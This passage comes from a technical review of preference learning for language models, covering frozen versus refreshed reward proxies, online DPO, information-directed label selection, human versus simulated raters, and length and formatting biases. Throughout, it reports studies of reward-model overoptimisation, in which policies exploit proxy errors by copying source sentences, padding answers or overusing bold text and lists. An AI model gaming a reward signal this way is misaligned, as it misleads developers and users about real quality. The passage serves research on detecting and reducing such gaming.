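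If this is why proxies help, the benefit should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the proxy raised the win rate by at most about one point. In the second, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a judge would have to know the human-written summary for every post. The proxy did not help in this task, although more offline training still helped a little.

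Both results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out others. Nobody could predict the overlap score well without seeing the human-written summary, so the proxy was probably poor, and a poor proxy wouldn't help under any theory. Practice on a model's own answers may also matter less when the answers are two words long. If better judgement were the whole explanation, Tang and colleagues' shuffled data should have worked, because it contained all the proxy's judgements.

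Some of the benefit of fresh samples may not depend on labelling them. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that offline methods need more varied comparisons because they can't properly limit how far the policy drifts. Their hybrid method, which beat DPO, trains on old comparisons but also samples the policy's current answers, without labels, to measure its KL divergence from the base policy. Swamy and colleagues point out, however, that such a KL penalty doesn't close the whole gap between offline and online methods.

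*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows in theory that standard DPO, online DPO and training against a proxy can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

### Spending some of the labels during the search

Even if a frozen proxy makes better use of old comparisons, it becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and new labels can correct this. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model less and less often on the policy's newest answers.

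Xiong and colleagues compare offline learning with online learning, where the labeller judges new answers during training, and with a hybrid that starts from a fixed set of labels and adds new ones. Their theory assumes that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights.

In the hybrid setting, the labeller compares an answer from the current policy with one from a reference policy, such as the base policy. This is simple, but the old comparisons have to be diverse, because nothing makes the search explore answers that they missed. Without diverse old comparisons, the second answer has to come from a policy that explores by producing answers whose difference in quality from the current policy's answers is most uncertain. This policy may move further from the current one only if doing so yields enough information.

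With exploration, the method no longer needs old comparisons that cover the best answers. Getting within ε of the best policy takes roughly d²/ε² labels, up to a constant factor, where d measures how complicated the preferences are. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many labels. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the policy is, which is another form of the argument that judging answers is easier than producing them. The guarantee covers only the best of the policies produced along the way, so a developer still has to find out which one that is.

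No exact formula exists for a large language model's uncertainty, so developers use rough substitutes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic compared answers from versions of Claude saved at different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Developers can also compare an ordinary answer with the winner of a best-of-n selection.

Xiong and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model in their own experiments. The offline methods had about 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid method had the same total, but started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 during training. They report that their methods clearly beat both standard DPO and a version of DPO trained on answers labelled by a frozen proxy.

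### What refreshing should buy

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict the value of refreshing. Split the distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of refreshing is therefore βd log k. It is larger when the search goes further (a higher d) and when the proxy is less robust (a higher β), but each doubling of the number of rounds, k, adds the same amount. Refreshing doesn't change the α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with ordinary noise in the proxy's scores.

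With the extra rounds, a developer can either stop at the distance where a single frozen proxy would have peaked, or run every round to its own peak and so travel much further. The formula gives the following results, relative to the peak of a single round.

| Rounds | Gain at the same total distance | Gain if every round runs to its peak | KL divergence in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
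| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 8 | 64 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 16 | 256 |

The third column can't stay accurate over many rounds, because it implies that quality can grow without limit with repeated refreshing. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption means that each new proxy must be as good around the current policy as the first was around the base policy, and that there is always as much left to improve. It probably also requires a full set of new comparisons each round. If a developer instead splits a fixed number of comparisons across k rounds, the early proxies have less data and will be less robust.

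Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where every refresh restarts the search, so the prediction relies more on that part of the curve the more often the proxy changes.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the refresh cycle four times. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, the policy had 410 million and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each round, the gold model provided new labels for answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

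In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence and fell below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much smaller. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every method tested still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The best approach was to train each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the fourth round, such a proxy had four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of its advantage probably came from having more data. A second version used only the latest 1,000 comparisons and still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement must have come from which answers the gold model had compared. (This version had four repeat runs, whereas the others had eight.)

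Keeping the old proxies was less useful than keeping the old comparisons. With small proxies, averaging the scores or weights of all proxies so far was no better overall than using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons by the fourth round.

Results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

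This is not a clean test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which describes a policy that carries on from round to round and covers only part of the distance each time. Wolf and colleagues' policies trained well past their peaks in the first round, so the next round started from a damaged policy. Their most reliable method returns to the base policy, so distances don't accumulate and a refresh improves the proxy without taking the policy any further. One would expect diminishing returns in that case, since even a perfect proxy could only raise the score to what a single run from the base policy can reach.

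### Choosing the pair worth asking about

Asghari and colleagues published the most ambitious comparison in March 2026. Their policy was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, and they used up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other everyday uses. They simulated human choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator drew each choice at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring answer and its labels were noisy, as people's are.

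| Method | Answers that the labeller compares | When the proxy learns from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the base policy | Once, after collecting all labels |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | After every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Two of the current policy's sixteen answers, picked at random | After every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair among the sixteen | After every 64 comparisons |

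With 200,000 comparisons, the periodic method trains about eight proxies and restarts both the proxy and the policy each time. The last two methods update both models about 3,100 times without restarting.

With continuous updating, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. In each update, an answer's training signal is the proxy's estimate of its chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. The two answers' signals sum to zero, so the policy gets no overall push towards what it writes. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it, but gave worse results.

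The information-directed method needs an estimate of the proxy's uncertainty. To get one, it adds 100 small networks, or heads, to the proxy's main network, and each head produces its own score. Each head combines the proxy's usual score with a fixed random function and a part trained on the labels. The random functions make the heads disagree at first. Where there are enough labels, the trained parts learn to cancel this disagreement, so the remaining disagreement shows where the labels provide little information. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the size of the model.

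For each of the 120 possible pairs, every head estimates the probability that the labeller will prefer the first answer, and the method picks the pair whose estimates vary most. If half the heads estimate 90% and the other half 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16, so the labeller's choice will show which heads are wrong. If every head estimates 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. All the heads then rate the two answers as about equally good, and a label would add little information.

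One test prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them decides how the comment is classified.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it reached the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. At the pace of the Skywork annotators, labelling would take seven to ten weeks instead of 15 months or more.

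The measured tenfold saving comes from updating continuously as well as from choosing better pairs. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on choosing informative comparisons at two to five times. They also gave their offline baseline some advantage by using the simulator to pick its best version on a separate set of prompts. But they developed every method by trial and error and don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

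They also project that their method will match a billion offline labels with one million, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted separately for each method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the saving grows as a power of n, which depends on the ratio of the two values of b. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold one at a million requires a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be only about 230-fold.

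A billion labels is also 5,000 times more than the offline method received in any experiment. The formula assumes that both methods will eventually win every comparison with enough labels. If the information-directed method levels off first, the saving will be smaller than projected. If offline training levels off first, no number of labels will let it match the information-directed method, so the ratio will be meaningless.

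Even the tenfold figure depends on the simulator, because it both supplied the labels and judged the final answers. As with any gold model, exploiting the simulator's quirks would look like an improvement, and a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster might also learn its quirks faster. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma are both Google models, so they may share some of these quirks.

### How often to ask, and about what

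Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the labeller's choices. This worked somewhat better than the offline method but far worse than the online method with a proxy. In their main method, the policy never learns directly from a label. Even for the pair that the labeller compared, it learns from the updated proxy's estimate. The labeller sees only one in sixteen of the policy's answers.

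A developer therefore has to decide how often to refresh the proxy and which outputs people should label. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals work better, but that retraining from scratch each time takes too much compute. Updating the existing models avoids that retraining, but the search still has to wait for people to label outputs. Reaching 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 batches. If 64 people worked at once and each choice took a minute, the search would wait about five hours in total. If each comparison took seven minutes, as in the study of text spans, the wait would be about a day and a half. A team working at the Skywork pace would take two to three months to complete one of the periodic method's intervals, so it would do better to refresh sooner with fewer labels.

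The results favour labelling the current policy's own answers and adding the new comparisons to the old ones rather than replacing them. Choosing the pairs on which the heads disagree makes each label more informative, but it can miss errors that the heads have in common. Because the heads share one main network and learn from the same choices, they can all overrate the same answer. The variance is then low, so the method gives that answer low priority for labelling, even though the search is most likely to exploit such answers. Setting aside some of the labels for the proxy's highest-scoring answers, however confident the heads are, would be a way to find these errors with little extra effort.

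## Experiments with human raters

Simulated labellers make long searches affordable to study, but they can share the proxy's errors and are often more consistent than people. Human raters don't share those errors, and they disagree in realistic ways. They also cost more, so most experiments with them run each method only once. The early experiments, from 2017 to 2023, used models far weaker than today's, but they tested several claims that Gao and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues and others later studied in simulation.

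### Live labels for games and robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without giving them access to the score. Contractors compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. A preference model was trained on their choices while the policy was trained against it, with new clips drawn from the current policy throughout. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons and each game used 5,500. The policies were then evaluated on the hidden score.

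In robotics, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels computed from the true score. In the games, they often did about as well as a set of computed labels 40% smaller. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the score itself. A policy rarely passes another car by chance, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q*bert, the policy never got beyond the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Every result with human labels comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

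Christiano and colleagues also tested a frozen proxy, using computed labels instead of human ones. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the proxy. This version did poorly in results averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the games. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training.

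The test was an extreme case. A policy at the start of training plays almost at random, so the proxy's training data contained hardly any competent play, and its coverage was about as bad as it could be. A language model usually writes passable answers before preference training, so a proxy trained on those answers has much better coverage from the start.

Contractors could label live in these experiments because each comparison took them only three to five seconds, whereas judging a pair of long texts can take several minutes. The human work for one task took between 30 minutes and five hours. Even so, one robot's progress became irregular when a contractor did not keep to the usual labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs on which three proxies disagreed most, but with computed labels this did worse than random choice on some tasks. Asghari and colleagues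 later used a similar method with 100 heads.

### Fresh labels against old ones

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared frozen and refreshed proxies using real human labels. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the offline version, people labelled only the base policy's outputs, and the proxy stayed frozen. In the online version, people also labelled the current policy's outputs during training, and the researchers retrained the proxy 19 times. Labellers picked the best of four outputs in both versions.

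To compare the finished policies, the researchers sampled outputs for 1,024 test inputs and took the majority verdict of three labellers on each.

| Task | Human labels for each version | Share of inputs on which the online version won |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a book excerpt in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a book excerpt with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 60,000 | 64% |
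| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.)

Fresh labels made no clear difference on the two style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. Quadrupling the number of offline labels barely helped either, since the policy trained on 20,000 labels won only 52% to 53% of the time against the one trained on 5,000.

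In summarisation, the online version's lead is well outside the sampling error of about three percentage points. But training runs with the same method can also turn out differently, and the researchers had only one run of each. On Reddit posts, for example, an online policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so luck in training can apparently move a result by ten points. A lead of 14 or 15 points on two datasets is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

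The online policies also learned to copy whole sentences from the text they were summarising, which the researchers didn't want. They did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers liked the copying so much that they preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues think that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. With live labels, a careless labeller's choices could reach the proxy before anyone noticed. Refreshing the proxy brings it closer to what labellers choose, which doesn't help if those choices are bad. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the proxy between batches, which leaves time for quality control.

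In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did something close to this at Anthropic. For about five weeks, they deployed new policies to crowdworkers roughly once a week, added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies. This produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without the weekly data, but the newer policies were also trained with about 20% more data and better settings.

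The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained by reinforcement learning against its own preference model. Each preference model learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons contained only answers from the original model. The other drew equally on the original model, best-of-n selection (usually with n = 16) and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

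Bai and colleagues' test is better evidence than Ziegler and colleagues' comparison, because the preference was clear and the task was open-ended conversation. Wolf and colleagues later found the same advantage with simulated labels when they held the number of comparisons fixed. But Bai and colleagues' test compares only one pair of runs, and each policy trained partly on prompts from its own set of comparisons, so the prompts differed too. The researchers also thought that their crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, which would have made the newer labels better for reasons unrelated to the answers. Finally, the test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of the best-of-n data. A developer can collect best-of-n data with a single early proxy and no retrained policy, so it would be useful to know how much of the benefit came from that data alone.

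### Longer searches, as people judge them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured overoptimisation with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, but this time the researchers collected labels in batches and trained the labellers closely. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

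"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used a frozen preference model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, to train several policies by reinforcement learning, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation against the model produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimisation, human ratings fell below the model's predictions and then declined, until higher model scores went with lower human ratings. A policy at a KL divergence of 250 wrote long, poor summaries with many quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

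Stiennon and colleagues didn't use this proxy for their final policies. They first collected about 17,600 more comparisons, about 15,000 of which included at least one summary produced by a search against an earlier proxy. The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, did well. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers had no comparison policy trained without the new labels, so it isn't clear how much those labels contributed.

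They also had people judge best-of-n summaries, with n up to 2,048. At the same average proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same in a simulation that used a gold model in place of human raters.

Two other studies had people judge best-of-n answers to general requests. Bai and colleagues used a policy and a proxy with 52 billion parameters each and tried n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the answers chosen with larger n. Dubois and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained their proxy on 10,000 human comparisons. People preferred the model's best-of-16 answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, 51% of the time. For best-of-1,024 answers, the figure was 50.7%, with a standard error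 of 1.8 points.

In the ideal case where proxy score and quality are jointly normal, going from 16 to 1,024 answers would nearly double the gain. Human raters saw no extra gain, so a developer with a similar proxy would have wasted 98% of the computation. Searching through 64 answers was still worthwhile with the larger proxy, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say whether the proxy's size, its training data or something else explains this.

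### When the proxy's predictions stop matching people's choices

A proxy is well calibrated if its scores predict how often people will prefer one answer to another. Bai and colleagues found that proxies trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out pairs, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

Accuracy fell when both answers had high scores. This matters for a search, which eventually has to choose between good answers. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Adding more good answers to the training data would fix only the second problem.

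Although their final proxy had learned from all three kinds of data, its accuracy still declined from one kind to the next. It correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs for the original model's answers, 70% for best-of-n answers and 67% for the weekly policies' answers.

Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest that much of this kind of decline comes from harder choices. They measured agreement on pairs of summaries from a policy trained only to imitate human-written summaries, then on pairs from a policy trained against the proxy.

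| Agreement between | Imitation policy's summaries | Optimised policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 70.8% (± 2.6) | 60.4% (± 5.9) |
| Proxy and labeller | 69.7% (± 1.1) | 62.3% (± 2.1) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. The proxy agreed with labellers less often after optimisation, but labellers also agreed with each other less often. By this measure, the proxy was still about as good as a single labeller, although the estimate of agreement between labellers is too uncertain to confirm this. A developer who sees a proxy's accuracy drop during a search should therefore check whether agreement between labellers has dropped too before concluding that the proxy has failed.

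Such a check would not show whether the proxy overrates the optimised policy as a whole, because both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. Bai and colleagues examined this directly by having crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. They converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, and calculated the ratings that the proxy's scores implied. The ratings from human comparisons rose considerably during training, but much less than the proxy's scores implied.

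Bai and colleagues found that a large part of the gap between the proxy's predictions and people's ratings came from differences in the conversations used, rather than from the policy exploiting the proxy's errors. In the test used for the predictions, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had started. With crowdworkers, the two policies being compared wrote every reply. When the researchers applied the proxy to these real conversations, its predictions were much closer to people's ratings. A proxy can therefore overstate progress simply because the developer tests the policy on conversations unlike those it will have with users.

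Since collecting human ratings is slow, Bai and colleagues also tested one proxy with another. They split their comparisons in half, trained a proxy on each half, then trained policies against the first proxy and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first proxy's were higher. Larger proxies were more robust.

This test needs no new labels, so any developer with a set of comparisons could run it. If the two proxies' scores diverge, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first proxy. If they agree, the policy could still be exploiting errors that both proxies share, because both learned from the same crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive for this reason, and nobody rated these policies to check for shared errors.

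### Checking simulated labellers against people

Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods twice. In one version, their pool of 13 simulated labellers supplied the training labels with added noise and judged the results without it. In the other, crowdworkers did both. Each version used 10,000 instructions for collecting training comparisons and 805 for testing, and the score was again the win rate against Davinci003.

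| Method | Win rate with simulated labels and judges | Win rate with human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-n winners | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Base policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Training on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Both columns rank the methods in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems tested and 0.94 without those the researchers didn't train themselves, such as GPT-4. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so some neighbouring methods are too close to separate, but reinforcement learning clearly beat the base policy in both versions.

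The simulation was much worse at predicting how highly people would rate a particular policy. When crowdworkers judged the policy trained by reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels, it won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the base policy. In the simulation, this method had produced a gain of ten points. Crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt 50% of the time, and one trained on human labels 55% of the time.

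The choice of simulator also affected whether a longer search seemed harmful. With human labels and judges, the win rate rose and then fell as the search got longer, and the noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and judge, the win rate did not fall. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the human judges found. A researcher who relied on this simulator would have chosen the wrong method and searched for too long.

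The GPT-4 prompt probably failed because its labels were too consistent. Low accuracy doesn't explain the failure, since the prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. A single human label differed from a majority of three about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy, which a search can exploit more easily. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with a perfectly consistent gold model, so inconsistency isn't necessary for it, but leaving inconsistency out can make a proxy look safer than it is.

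These results give some reason to trust simulations about which method is better, provided the simulated labels are about as noisy as people's. They give much less reason to trust simulations about how large an improvement is or when a search should stop. Asghari and colleagues' simulator produced noisy labels, so their finding that continuous updates beat a frozen proxy may well hold for people, but how much the updates reduce the number of labels needed is less certain. Dubois and colleagues compared only methods with a frozen proxy or no proxy, so they didn't test whether simulations predict the benefit of updating the proxy.

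### What later studies add

Later work has repeatedly confirmed that quality can rise and then fall. Besides the gold-model experiments, *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) found this pattern when training Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters to respond to people seeking counselling. The models' win rates rose and then fell when they trained with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, but were steadier when they trained on comparisons of answers the base model had written. The smaller model also won more often this way, while the larger one only matched its best result from the fixed set. This was a single round with no refresh, so the benefit came from using the model's own answers.

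In Frick and colleagues' more recent experiment on Chatbot Arena, people judged policies trained with frozen proxies. These raters thought the best proxy improved the chatbot, but several popular ones did not. Each policy had only one round of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much further the search could have gone.

Some tasks have a measure of success that doesn't depend on human ratings. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a policy on a mixture of the environment's reward and scores from a frozen proxy for human preferences, then measures whether the agent reaches its goal without a collision. This is a good test of whether the proxy helps with navigation, but it can't show whether people would like the agent's behaviour.

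Using simulated labellers, Wolf and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues made far more detailed comparisons of refreshing the preference model than Ziegler and colleagues or Bai and colleagues could make with human labellers. Experiments with both kinds of labeller found that labels on the current policy's answers can help. These studies show how much the labels help, and how often a developer should collect them, only for simulated labellers.

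A developer could check the answers with people for much less than it costs to label the training data. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for their 10,000 training comparisons and $242 to have people judge one finished model. For about the same price as that evaluation, people could compare two policies' responses to 805 instructions, with one policy trained using a frozen proxy and the other using a refreshed proxy. This would measure the preference to within about 3.5 percentage points. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that the developer should also train each policy more than once, since two runs of the same method may differ by more than that.

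## Systems built with a proxy, and the biases they took on

Developers who build a system with a proxy usually describe only one version of it, so readers can't compare it with a version trained another way. Some of their records still contain enough measurements to trace a proxy's bias from its training data to the finished system's answers.

### The best-documented open recipe

Dong and colleagues published their data, code and settings. To build the proxy, they pooled comparisons from ten public datasets after dropping about a tenth of the data as meaningless, mislabelled or too close to judge.

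| Source of comparisons | Who chose the better answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 115,396 |
| Reddit replies | People, by voting | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People | 26,874 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 |
| Three smaller datasets | GPT-4 | 24,155 |

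OpenAI's models labelled about 68% of the pairs, so this proxy for human preferences mostly predicts GPT-4's judgments. Those judgments probably matter less in UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset that pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones.

The proxy then stayed frozen for all three rounds of 20,000 prompts. Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time. Five of the six sources of prompts had also supplied comparisons for the proxy, so it judged new answers to familiar kinds of questions.

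| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline training | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds with the proxy | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a policy's answer beats one from a version of GPT-4 on 805 prompts, with a correction for length. MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, and Arena-Hard reports a win rate on 500 difficult prompts.

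The rise from 22.5 to 31.3 may not be due to the proxy, because the offline policy trained on a different dataset, Nectar, so the two policies differ in their prompts, answers and labels. When Dong and colleagues repeated the three rounds with another proxy, UltraRM-13B, the policy scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below the offline policy. Experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues are better evidence that proxy labels help, because they used the same comparisons for both methods.

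The judge is a bigger problem. GPT-4 judges all three benchmarks and also supplied most of the proxy's labels, so the benchmarks can miss errors just as a gold model with the proxy's biases would. The scores also depend on how the judge is set up. The same policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 31.3 to 37.2 under a different configuration that agreed better with people.

Dong and colleagues had another version of the policy that scored higher than the one they published, with 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but it did much worse on academic tests. They chose the published version after a human evaluation on randomly selected prompts. That version, which has eight billion parameters, still narrowly beat the June 2023 release of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, by 31.3 to 30.2, but clearly lost to it on the other two benchmarks.

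### Length

Dong and colleagues also measured how much their proxy favoured long answers. They had the starting model write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts and calculated the correlation between an answer's length and its score. The correlation averaged 0.06 for their proxy and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. The difference may come partly from three datasets in their pool in which the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

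Even these small correlations can bias the policy towards longer answers, because it trains on the best and worst of sixteen answers rather than on random pairs. If length and score are jointly normal, a proxy with a correlation of 0.06 scores the longer of two random answers higher 52% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.19 does so 56% of the time. For the best and worst of sixteen, those figures rise to about 56% and 68%. The policy trains on tens of thousands of these pairs, and it is easier to make answers longer than to make them better.

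The trained policy's answers became much longer than the starting model's. Dong and colleagues tried to correct this by subtracting 0.001 points per character from the proxy's score. To tie with an answer 1,000 characters shorter, an answer must therefore score one point higher before the penalty, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people would prefer it.

| Training | Average answer length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
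|---|---|---|---|
| Their proxy | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Their proxy with a length penalty | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| UltraRM-13B | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The penalty made answers 42% shorter. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7. A developer using only one of these benchmarks would adopt or reject the penalty depending on which one they chose.

Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard also needs a correction for length, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. That would explain the drop if the missing text was padding. But Arena-Hard's prompts are difficult, and good answers may need to be long, in which case a penalty applied equally to every character would remove useful content. The other tests are inconclusive. With the penalty, the policy did slightly better on four academic benchmarks, including two of coding, and slightly worse on mathematics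 and truthfulness. To settle the question, people would have to compare the long and short answers to the same difficult prompts.

Length doesn't fully explain the benchmark scores. The policy trained with UltraRM-13B wrote the longest answers but scored lower than the unpenalised policy on both benchmarks. UltraRM-13B is also much less accurate on reasoning and safety, so its policy learned from worse judgements in general.

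### Bold text and lists

Dong and colleagues noticed that their policy's answers also used more bullet points, numbered lists and bold text after training, and they thought this clearer structure was a key reason for the higher win rates. For example, when asked what gremolata, an Italian garnish, is, the offline policy wrote a paragraph, while the policy trained with the proxy listed the ingredients one by one.

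Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much formatting alone affects judges' preferences. For each formatting feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed only that feature, and counted how often each judge preferred the original. A judge that ignores formatting would prefer the original about half the time. The judges included FsfairX, a reward model trained on Dong and colleagues' pooled data, and ArmoRM, which both Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used in place of human labellers.

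| Feature | FsfairX | ArmoRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 98% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| Links | 64.5% | 27% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 28.5% | 88.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 34.5% | 80.5% |
| Emojis | 15% | 55% | 86.8% |

With 200 pairs, a figure near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points, but most of these preferences are far larger. A policy that learned only to put words in bold would probably have looked better in the experiments that used ArmoRM as the judge.

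Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing lists from a dataset, and a proxy trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, around a hundred pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. The same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Ordinary comparisons would probably have a weaker effect, because their answers differ in many ways and formatting is rarely the only explanation for the choice.

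Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the way a policy is trained affects how much of the bias it takes on. They deliberately biased a proxy towards bold text and lists. In one test, the proxy labelled the starting policy's answers to 60,000 prompts all at once. In the other, it labelled three sets of 20,000, with fresh answers from the updated policy each time. The policy trained in three rounds used much more bold text and many more lists than the one trained all at once. After its first round, it was already about as biased as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts.

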